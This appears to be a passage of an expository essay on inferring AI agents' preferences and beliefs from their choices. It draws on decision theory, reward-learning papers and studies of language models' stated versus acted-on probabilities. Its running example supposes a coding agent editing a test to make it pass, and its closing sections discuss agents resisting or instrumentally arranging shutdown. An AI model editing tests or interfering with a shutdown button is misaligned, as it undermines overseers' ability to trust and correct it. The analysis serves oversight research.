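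The shopper who bought two pears when pears were expensive and two apples when apples were expensive made purchases that fit no single utility function for fruit. But if she made them on successive days, her future looked different each day, and W allows her ranking of fruit to depend on how good her future looks. She could prefer pears under one outlook and apples under another. Since no two dates have quite the same outlook, purchases on different dates never contradict each other.

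Some people give in to immediate rewards against their own long-term wishes. Kubler shows that for any sequence of market choices such a person makes, some fully consistent consumer would have made the same choices. He notes that experiments, and devices people use to limit their own future choices, might reveal the difference.

Uncertainty adds a test only in special cases. Suppose two states are equally likely in the last period of the consumer's plan, and she can buy one security that pays in the first state and another that pays in the second. If the first security costs more but she buys more of it, and so consumes more in the first state, no Kreps–Porteus preference fits her choice. An observer who can't see the last period can't apply this test.

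Kubler gets a test that applies at every date by assuming that the ranking of today's goods doesn't depend on the future. The shopper's two purchases then violate the theory again. The assumption doesn't help when there is only one good, because there is no ranking of today's goods to contradict. Stronger assumptions allow more tests. In *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, Echenique, Imai and Saito derive revealed-preference tests for the standard model in economics, in which a consumer adds up concave utilities from each date and discounts later ones at a constant rate. They apply these tests to data from two experiments.

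### Outcomes described too coarsely

Reinforcement learning usually avoids this emptiness by making the strong assumption that a Markov reward function describes the agent's goal. Such a function scores each step according to the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but ignores everything earlier. An observer who makes this assumption can rule out many possible preferences, but the agent's real preferences may be ones that no Markov reward function can express.

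Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways a designer might specify a task for a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works. For example, an agent on a grid may be allowed to go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward function makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

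Some arithmetic shows what goes wrong. Suppose a coding agent writes two modules and can use library A or library B in each. It doesn't mind which, but it wants both modules to use the same one. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for using A and B in the first module, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards in the second. With discount factor γ, the four possible totals are

AA: a₁ + γa₂  
BB: b₁ + γb₂  
AB: a₁ + γb₂  
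BA: b₁ + γa₂

The totals for AA and BB add up to the same amount as the totals for AB and BA. So AA and BB can't both be better than AB and BA, whatever the rewards. An observer who assumes a Markov reward and watches this agent write two modules with A will conclude that it likes A, or at least doesn't mind it, in each module separately, because the observer's hypotheses don't include a preference for matching.

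A reward function can sometimes express an agent's preference only by adding one the agent doesn't have. Suppose an agent chooses A or B at each of two steps and finds every combination equally good except BB, which it wants to avoid. If AA, AB and BA have the same total reward, then A and B must earn the same reward at each step, so BB has that total too. A small penalty for each use of B ranks BB last, but it also ranks AA above AB and BA, even though the agent finds all three equally good. Abel and colleagues prove that this happens in a two-state environment.

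They also looked at how common such tasks are. In small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and checked whether a reward function could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, this was possible for only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm quickly finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even when no single function works in all of them. A reward function that correctly describes an agent in one test environment may therefore fail in the next, even though the agent's task is the same.

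One of their counterexamples, a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, is less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences between histories, or lotteries over histories. On that basis, the two policies are equally good because they lead to the same events.

The matching preference can't be dismissed in this way. Bowling and colleagues show that if an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility, some reward function represents them, provided that the reward for each step may depend on everything that came before. (One of the four is completeness, so an agent with preference gaps has no such reward function.) For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. For a first step t and two possible continuations,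 X and Y, the preference for "t, then X" over "t, then Y" must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for X over Y, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken or remove a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it. The agent with the two libraries prefers A in the second module after using A in the first, and B after using B, so its preference reverses, which violates the fifth axiom.

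Attitudes to risk can also violate the fifth axiom. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it will choose 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1. Someone who saw only the second step would see the agent turn down the larger reward about half the time. The agent would look indifferent or careless, although it follows a strict rule of bringing its total to 1.

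The remedy is to record more in the state. If the second state shows which library the agent used in the first module, a reward of 1 for matching it expresses the preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) generalizes this to scores given to whole trajectories. If each state records the entire trajectory so far, any such score can be split into rewards for individual steps, where each reward is the score after the step minus the score before it. For example, if the scores after successive steps are 3, 2 and 7, starting from 0, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7.

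But a state that records everything never recurs, and an observer who assumes such a state runs into the same problem as with Shah's twitching robot. The observer needs a state that records the things the agent cares about and little else. Some formal languages allow intermediate amounts of memory. A reward machine, for example, keeps track of a few facts about what has happened and changes the rewards accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express an ordering much like the one with the libraries, in which using two different actions is better than using either one twice. Linear temporal logic, which describes goals with statements such as "the agent eventually reaches this state", can express it too. However, Markov rewards can express other orderings that linear temporal logic can't, so changing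 the language may only change which preferences the observer can't consider.

### The wrong menu

An observer can describe outcomes at the right level of detail and still be wrong about which ones the agent saw as options. Suppose the coding agent never considered editing the test. It then continued because it preferred P to R, and repaired the fault because it saw no other option. The log is still "Continue, repair", but it now fits three rankings instead of two, and the third is E, P, R. An observer who takes the repair as proof that the agent ranks P first may be overlooking a preference for editing the test that the agent would have acted on if it had thought of it.

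Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan study such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their experiments a robot observes a simulated human, but the same reasoning applies when a human observes a robot. The simulated human crosses a 20-by-20 grid, with lava in some cells, to reach a goal. She picks the best path from the set she considers. The robot sees this path and infers how she values lava and extra time, using a version of the logit model and an assumption about which paths she considered.

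Some mistakes about which options the human had considered did no harm on average, but others led the robot to infer the opposite of her actual preferences. In one case, the human considered only long paths and took one because it had less lava than the alternative. The robot assumed that her other options were all shorter and had even less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and delay.

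If the robot's assumed menu includes the paths that the human considered and rejected, her chosen path is better than at least those, which limits how wrong the robot can be. Without them, her path may be the worst on the menu. This suggests that an observer who is unsure of an agent's menu should take particular care to include the options the agent rejected, even if that means including some it never considered.

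An agent may also misread the menu it receives. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) bases its theory of AI systems that make recommendations on this possibility. For example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature, and the AI, which understands "economics literature" broadly, recommends a paper from a political science journal. In the model, the AI replaces the menu S with its own interpretation, I(S), and then picks the option it ranks highest in I(S). The interpretation may leave out options that are in S or add options that are not. The model requires only that if one menu contains another, the interpretation of the first contains the interpretation of the second.

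Under this model, a single choice reveals no preference, because an AI that picks x from {x, y} may have read the menu as containing only x. The observer needs two choices from menus of different sizes. Suppose the AI picks y from a small menu and x from a larger one that includes everything in the small one. It must have seen y in the small menu, so y was also in its interpretation of the larger menu. It picked x there instead, so it prefers x to y. Kops and Tsakas prove that applying this reasoning to pairs of menus and linking the results into chains yields every preference that the choices reveal.

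An observer often can't infer an agent's whole ranking from its choices. In one example, an observer knows what the AI chooses from every menu that can be made from x, y and z, but can establish only that it ranks x above y; z could be anywhere in the ranking. The AI's recommendations may therefore match what a user would have chosen from every menu even though its preferences differ from the user's.

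The observer can recover the full ranking under a stricter condition, which is that the AI's interpretation of one menu contains its interpretation of another only if the first menu really contains the second. The observer can then find the interpretation by offering menus with a single option. Such menus revealed nothing about what the toy squirrel liked, but here they show what the AI takes each option to be. In an extreme case, an AI that ranks x above y and y above z reads x as y, y as z and z as x. Offered y and z, it reads them as z and x and picks x, which was not on the menu. The observer can still work out its ranking.

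## How do an agent's beliefs limit what its choice shows?

An agent can correctly identify its options and still be wrong or unsure about what each one will lead to. The inferences so far from "Continue" depend on the assumption that the coding agent knew what each action would lead to. In practice, it would have to start a repair without knowing whether the repair would work.

Decision theorists usually analyse such choices using expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action as the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. A choice therefore depends on both the agent's probabilities and its utilities, as it did for Savage's cook with the doubtful egg, but an observer cannot see either of them.

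### Two unknowns behind one action

Leave aside the option of editing the test for a moment. Suppose that a successful repair is worth 1 to the agent, a failed repair is worth 0, and reporting the failure is worth r. Let p be the probability the agent gives to a successful repair. The expected utility of continuing is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so an agent that maximises expected utility continues if p is greater than r. Ignoring ties, "Continue" shows only that p exceeds r.

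An agent with p = 0.9 and r = 0.8 continues because it is confident, although it thinks reporting is nearly as good as a successful repair. An agent with p = 0.3 and r = 0.2 also continues, but it expects to fail and thinks reporting is little better than failure. If both learned that half of such repairs succeed, the first would report and the second would continue.

Even an agent with the opposite goal could act the same way. Suppose it wants the repair to fail, valuing failure at 1 and success at 0, and believes the probability of success is only 0.1. Continuing is then worth 0.9 to it, the same as to the confident agent.

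If the observer initially thinks all combinations of p and r between 0 and 1 are equally likely, seeing "Continue" raises the average estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers that of r from 0.5 to 0.33. Learning p separately narrows the range of r most when p is low. If the agent gave the repair a probability of 0.95, r could be anything below 0.95, and the average estimate of r is 0.475. If the agent gave it 0.1 and continued anyway, r must be below 0.1.

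This last inference fails if the observer has overlooked an option. Suppose the agent can edit the test after a failed repair and values that outcome at e. Continuing is then worth p + (1 − p)e. With p = 0.3 and e = 0.5, this is 0.65, so the agent continues even if r, the value of reporting, is 0.6. An observer who overlooked editing would conclude that r is below 0.3 and mistake a willingness to edit tests for a strong dislike of reporting.

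The observer could separate p from r by controlling p, for example by telling the agent the chance of success in each of a series of jobs. If the agent reports whenever the chance is below 0.8 and continues whenever the chance is higher, r is 0.8. Researchers use lotteries to measure utility in much the same way. The method assumes that the agent believes the stated chances and that hearing them doesn't change how much it values reporting.

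An observer who can't control an agent's beliefs can estimate them together with its utilities. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that does this for people walking to restaurants. In one case, a walker takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café. She might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. If she was confident that it was open, her route is most plausible when she also values noodles highly. But if she thought it was closed, how much she likes noodles makes no difference to how plausible her route is. The program therefore assigns probabilities to a range of combinations of belief and utility, and these depend partly on the observer's prior assumptions.

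### When bets don't reveal beliefs

Observing more choices does not always separate an agent's beliefs from its values. In Savage's theory, someone who would rather win £100 if it rains than £100 if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this inference assumes that £100 is worth the same to her in the rain as in the snow. If the value of a prize depends on which event occurs, the agent has what is called state-dependent utility.

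*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explores the problem using a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith, a surgeon, has a wife who needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, and suppose £x is worth x to him if she lives. What his bets reveal then depends on how much he would value money if she died.

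Perhaps he would become more cautious if she died, so that £x would then be worth only √x to him. His bets would then seem to contradict each other. Suppose some event has a 10 per cent chance and can occur only if she lives. With a prize of £100, he would rather bet on that event, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, than on her death, which is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of £9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Switching bets when the prize changes violates one of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist can at least tell that something is wrong.

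Other reactions give no such warning. If her death would leave him too devastated to care about any sum of money, he sees no value in a bet that pays if she dies. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and Savage's method implies that he is certain she will live. If he would instead enjoy money half as much after her death, his choices again satisfy the axioms, but the method implies that he puts her chance of survival at two thirds. A husband who did believe that, and who would enjoy money equally either way, would make the same choice as him between any two bets.

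An agent's choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities. We can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities so they add to 1. The products keep the same proportions, so every choice stays the same. Baccelli concludes that even perfectly consistent preferences establish only that the agent gives some probability to each event in which it cares what it receives.

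The same thing could happen with a coding agent. Suppose an overseer offers it points for correctly predicting whether its patch will work, and points matter half as much to it when the patch fails. If it thinks success and failure are equally likely, it will bet as if it put the chance of success at two thirds.

Baccelli argues that a complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices, such as a ranking of hypothetical situations the agent could never choose between. Decision theorists usually allow an exception for agents that can influence which event occurs, such as a coding agent that can affect whether its repair works.

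### Choices between partial trajectories

Developers often train AI systems by showing a person two short stretches of behaviour and asking which is better. Here the person is the chooser and the AI system is the observer, but the problem is the same, because the person's answers depend on her beliefs as well as her goals. An observer can learn more if each option shows the outcome as well as the action.

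Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three assumptions about how people score what they see:

Partial return: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)  
Cumulative advantage: Σ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)]  
Bootstrapped return: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(z)

Each sum runs over the steps of the trajectory, and r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. V\*(s) is the total reward expected from state s onwards under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the total expected if the agent takes action a first and then follows that policy. Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the third formula, z is the state in which the trajectory ends and V(z) is the person's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward still to come.

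In one example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, so each step earns a reward of −1 and reaching the treasure earns a large positive reward. Trajectory A is one step to the left, towards the edge of the grid. Trajectory B is longer and earns −2. The person prefers B if she believes the left edge is a dead end, but she prefers A if she believes a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, because the treasure would then be close.

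Partial return favours A, −1 to −2, whatever the agent believes. Cumulative advantage takes her beliefs into account, but it can mislead a learner when they are false. Suppose she chooses A because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around. A learner that uses the true layout, and assumes she does too, will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

Under bootstrapped return, the learner can attribute her choice to a false expectation. Suppose she thinks the left edge is worth 9 in future reward and the end of B is worth 7. A then scores −1 + 9 = 8 and B scores −2 + 7 = 5, so she chooses A. If she had the same goal but thought the left edge was a dead end, with a V of only 4, A would score −1 + 4 = 3 and she would choose B.

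Marklund and Van Roy prove that a person's preferences can be separated from her beliefs under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents her preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories. The second links those preferences to her preferences between the short, partial trajectories she sees. It requires that she has beliefs, possibly false, about how the future will unfold, and that she prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that continues the first according to those beliefs to the one that continues the second. As stated, the second axiom excludes beliefs that an early mistake does permanent damage, but Marklund and Van Roy extend the result to some cases that violate it.

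Given these axioms, some reward function r and value function V together account for all of the person's preferences between partial trajectories. In any such pair, r represents her preferences over infinite trajectories. A learner that observes enough of her choices can therefore recover her goal without knowing her beliefs or assuming they are true.

When two trajectories end in the same state z, the agent expects the same future after both. The value it expects from z onward, V(z), therefore cancels out, and its choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

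To test this, they simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. They often disagreed about which of two short trajectories was better, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. When no pair of trajectories ended in the same state, the learner needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. Including pairs that did end in the same state made learning faster.

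A learner can get a person's goal backwards if it wrongly assumes that she judges actions by partial return, the reward earned during the observed steps. Suppose one action earns nothing but leads to a state she values at 1, while another earns 0.5 but leads to a state she values at −1. She prefers the first because its total value is 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. If this choice appears often enough in the data, the learner will infer that the first action is rewarding in itself. In chess, it might similarly conclude that someone who wants only to win also wants to capture queens.

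The theorem doesn't help an observer who sees only the choice "Continue". Marklund and Van Roy point out that their method relies on trajectories that contain outcomes, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the observer sees only actions, which may not show whether the agent is getting what it wants. Comparing trajectories can also involve options that nobody could offer the agent. Mr Smith could say whether he would rather have £10 and a living wife or £100 and a dead one, but nobody can give him that choice. An observer could, however, show a coding agent pairs of finished logs that end in the same state and ask which it prefers, though the agent's judgements about logs might differ from what it does when it writes one.

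### Fitting the costs behind a diagnosis

An observer can also ask a language model for the probability. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever or infant colic. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it couldn't decide, they counted that as deferring.

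They then assumed that a model tries to avoid three costs: the cost of a false positive (c₊), the cost of a false negative (c₋) and the cost of deferring (d). If the patient has the condition with probability p, the expected costs are

Diagnose the condition: (1 − p)c₊  
Rule it out: p c₋  
Defer: d

For example, if the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring, the model should rule out the condition when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. The researchers used the logit model to find the penalties that made each model's decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, because multiplying all the penalties and the noise in the decisions by the same factor fits the choices equally well.

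Researchers measured consistency by counting how often a model's decision was the best one given the probability it reported and a set of costs. They also asked each model to state the costs itself.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
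| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the stated costs for three of the four models, and slightly better for Llama. The comparison favors the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match those decisions. A high score is also less informative when a model almost always defers, as some did on some tasks, because a very low cost of deferring then fits nearly every case.

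All the models tended to rate false negatives as worse, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient raised Llama's consistency score to 60.4 per cent but lowered DeepSeek's to 32.4 per cent. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models struggle to describe the costs they act on. However, their prompt asked what the relative costs *should* be, so a model, like a doctor, could have answered sincerely and still acted on different costs.

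The last column of the table raises a problem for measuring r by telling the coding agent p. Adding a probability to the prompt, even one the model had given earlier, made the models defer less, as if deferring had become more costly. When Yamin and colleagues supplied accurate probabilities and predicted the benefit by assuming that the costs stayed fixed, the correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they used costs refitted to the new decisions. So a prompt meant to change only a model's beliefs seems to have changed its apparent preferences too.

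### Does the reported probability drive the decision?

The fitted costs are reliable only to the extent that the reported probability matches the belief behind the decision. The same group tested that assumption on these tasks and models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

If a model reports the same 30 per cent probability of a condition for every patient in a group, but diagnoses it more often in those who have it, its decisions must reflect information that its reports leave out. The researchers found evidence of such information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was often small. Knowing the decision as well as the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for DeepSeek and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for Llama.

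They also tested whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. This clearly held in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama on fever.

The researchers prove that if a model passes both tests, some approximately rational agent that really held the reported beliefs would behave the same way. The proof doesn't assume any particular costs, but it does assume the agent's utility depends only on its action and the patient's true condition. If utility could also depend on the description of the patient, any decisions would fit. Passing the tests would still not prove that a model's reports are sincere, and the researchers note that a sophisticated agent could deceive them.

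The fitted costs can be wrong if a model's reported probabilities differ systematically from those it acts on. Suppose a model always reports half the odds that it acts on. Its reports would contain the same information as its beliefs and put patients in the same order, so it could pass both tests. But when it chose between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out, a false negative would look twice as costly, relative to a false positive, as it was to the model. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random noise to the reported probabilities barely changed the fitted costs. This suggests that careless reporting has little effect, but it doesn't rule out distortion from reports that all err in the same direction.

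Telling the model the penalties for each error helps to detect such a distortion. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different responses to each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Some of the prompts set the same decision problem in three ways. For example, a prompt could set a threshold of one third by stating it directly, by saying that a false negative was twice as bad as a false positive, or by describing action as a bet that would win two points or lose one. A model that reported half its real odds but followed these instructions would start to act at a reported probability of 20 per cent.

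Of the models whose thresholds are illustrated, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models were further off and changed their thresholds with the wording, often needing a higher probability before they would bet. A model could still misreport its beliefs and misapply the costs in ways that cancel out, but the errors would have to cancel across several thresholds and wordings.

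Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses to a case. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well. For the best models, the reported probability alone provided over 90 per cent of that predictive power. These results are better evidence for using reported probabilities than the diagnosis studies gave for older models, but they come from single decisions rather than long jobs.

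A coding agent deciding whether to continue has to judge its own chance of success, which is a different kind of belief from a diagnosis. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examined this kind of choice by having models decide whether to take on contracts. The models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The test was fairly lenient, since it allowed any utility function that increased with profit.

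The observer also has to ask for the agent's belief at the right moment. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had produced. A fresh conversation may therefore produce a different belief from the one that led to a particular "Continue". The observer would do better to copy the agent just before it acts, with all its reasoning so far, and ask the copy for p, so that the question can't influence what the original does. If the copy answers 0.3 and the original continues, r is below 0.3, provided the answer is sincere and the agent isn't planning to edit the test.

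## How does an agent's way of planning limit what one step shows?

So far, the coding agent has ranked the outcomes the same way at both menus. Suppose instead that it initially ranks repair first, reporting second and editing the test last (P, R, E), but will prefer editing the test to repairing the fault once it has continued and sees how tedious the repair will be. Its choice at the first menu then depends on how it plans. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of planning.

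A naive agent picks the plan that ranks highest by its current preferences and takes the first step, without checking whether it will still prefer the second step when it gets there. At the next menu, it chooses the same way. It therefore continues, planning to repair the fault, but then edits the test instead.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and considers only plans it would carry out. It uses backward induction, working out what it would choose at the last menu and reasoning back from there. It foresees that continuing would end in an edited test, which it currently ranks last, so it reports the failure.

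A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it later prefers to do something else. It continues and repairs the fault.

| Way of planning | Log | What an observer would infer by assuming a fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continue, edit | E is first |
| Sophisticated | Report | R is first |
| Resolute | Continue, repair | P is first |

All three agents initially ranked P first. An observer who assumes a fixed ranking infers this correctly only for the resolute agent, and even then doesn't learn that the agent came to prefer editing.

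"Report" is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. From a sophisticated agent, it shows only that the agent ranks reporting above whatever it expects to do at the second menu. The agent might rank P first but expect to edit the test, or rank E first but expect to repair the fault. "Continue" still shows that the agent did not rank R first when it chose, because an agent that did would report under all three ways of planning. The second action is harder to interpret, because a naive or sophisticated agent follows its ranking at that moment, while a resolute agent follows the one it started with.

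An agent's ranking can change in this way even if the reward for each step stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. It can also go home, for 0, instead of buying or instead of exercising. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before it buys, the full plan is worth

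−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than going home. After it has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is better. A naive agent buys the membership and never uses it, a sophisticated agent goes home at once, and a resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. An observer who saw the sophisticated agent go home might conclude that it didn't think the benefits were worth the effort, although at that moment it ranked buying and exercising above everything else.

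Discounting by a constant factor γ, as in most reinforcement learning, is the only kind that never causes such reversals. Under constant-factor discounting, the three ways of planning lead to the same choices. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents that don't discount by a constant factor, even a complete policy generally provides too little information about the reward function to identify the best policy.

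An observer could learn more by offering the coding agent another choice before the first menu. Suppose it can lock the test file, making it impossible to edit, by accepting a small penalty. The sophisticated agent would lock the file, then continue and repair the fault. The other two would not, because both expect to repair the fault anyway. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) starts from choices of this kind, namely an agent's preferences between whole decision trees, and expresses sophistication as an axiom about them.

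An observer who sees only the path an agent takes has a harder task. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) describes testing for inconsistent preferences from such data as very challenging, but shows that it becomes tractable in an abstract model of choice if the observer sees several paths.

### Planning with preference gaps

Agents with preference gaps can also end up with a worse option than they could have had if they don't plan ahead. The agent with several versions of a program preferred A+, which was slightly faster, to A, but had a preference gap between each of these and the more readable B. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. If it looks only one step ahead and swaps only for something it prefers, it will refuse B and never get A+. If it instead accepts any swap it has no preference against, it might swap A+ for B and then B for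 A, which it likes less than the A+ it started with.

A plan is strictly dominated if the agent prefers the result of another available plan. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that preference gaps lead agents to follow strictly dominated plans. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen replies that their argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that plans further ahead can have preference gaps and still avoid strictly dominated plans.

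Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, extends one that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option that it ranks below another, and then any remaining option that ties with a discarded one. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences are not transitive. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds that if several plans are acceptable now, the agent drops any that it had reason to reject earlier.

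When the agent holds A and can reach A+ through B, it can plan to keep A, swap once and stay with B, or swap twice and get A+. The rule excludes keeping A, because A+ is better, and permits the other two plans. When the agent starts with A+ and can reach A through B, the rule permits keeping A+ or swapping once for B, because B is not worse than A+ or A. It excludes swapping twice, because A is worse than A+. So if the agent swaps for B, it stays with B, even though it has no preference between B and A at the second menu.

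In the first of these cases, the agent has no preference between A and B, yet the rule requires it to swap A for B because both permissible plans begin with that swap. An observer who saw only the swap, and didn't know that A+ came next, might wrongly infer that the agent preferred B to A.

Petersen proves that naive agents that follow the rule avoid dominated plans if they know where each action leads. The result also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For sophisticated agents, it holds without that restriction. Resolute agents avoid dominated plans by definition, because they choose an undominated plan and keep to it. So preference gaps don't force an agent to act against its own interests.

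Another worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that an agent following the rule might gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when the agent can anticipate all the choices it might face. They describe a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily and starts walking. If it heads toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. Both plans were permissible. In the same way, if the coding agent ranks E last and has a gap between P and R, then "Continue, repair" shows only that it chose one permissible plan, and it might report the failure in the next identical job.

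In the comments on the post, Wentworth replied that the difference between a mandatory option and one that the agent merely chooses may not matter for shutting down an AI system. As Wentworth understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If one permissible plan ends with someone pressing the shutdown button and another ends with nobody pressing it, an agent that has picked the second might actively stop its operators from pressing the button. Wentworth concluded that such an agent completes all its preferences at the start, and that safety depends on the resulting behaviour.

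Petersen answered that permissibility matters because an agent has no reason to make one of two permissible outcomes more likely. But Petersen agreed that this is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down. Elliott Thornley's proposal, which prompted this work and also led to the coin-collecting agents, adds further conditions on how an agent chooses between lotteries. Wentworth then restated the problem in terms of revealed preference, saying that a safe agent should refuse to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed, but should still spend them on better results within each case. Petersen had not yet analysed an agent that satisfied both the rule and all of Thornley's conditions, so the exchange left open whether such an agent would behave this way.

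Another participant in the discussion applied the case of A, B and A+ to shutdown. Suppose the agent is running in A and A+ and shut down in B. If it can reach A+ only through B, it may arrange its own shutdown as a step towards a better running state. It would then be influencing the shutdown button without preferring either position for its own sake. Petersen correctly replied that the rule leaves the agent free to stop at B, but the agent still has to take the first step, from A to B.

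The argument about the mule doesn't cover choices that the agent never imagined it would face. Suppose it chooses B over A+, believing this is its last choice, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A. An extended version of the rule tells it never to take an option if it knew it could have had a better one, so it must refuse A, although it has no preference between A and B. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. If its preferences are transitive and no chance events occur, it always chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

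The theorems settle whether agents with gaps can avoid dominated plans, but not whether adopting a plan amounts to having a preference, which Petersen treats as a conceptual matter. Petersen's distinction between the two helps an observer predict what the agent will choose from a new menu. Someone who has to stop the agent partway through its current task has more reason to care about the plan it is already following.

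### Any pattern of choices

The sophisticated agent that reported the failure also violates the weak axiom. It gets R from the full set of outcomes {R, P, E}. If someone locks the test file, the agent continues and repairs the fault, so it gets P from {R, P}. No single strict ranking can rationalise both choices, but two rankings can, if the agent has one at the first menu and the other at the second.

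Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, prove that whatever a system picks from each menu drawn from a finite set of options, a single decision tree can produce exactly those picks. A different decision-maker, with its own strict ranking of the options, may act at each point in the tree, and all of them reason by backward induction. When an option is unavailable, the branches that lead only to it disappear.

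A tree can produce even bizarre patterns of choice. Suppose a system picks 1 from {1, 2}, 1 from {1, 3} and 2 from {2, 3}, but 3 from {1, 2, 3}. It picks from the full menu the one option it never picks from a pair. Bossert and Sprumont draw a tree that produces these choices.

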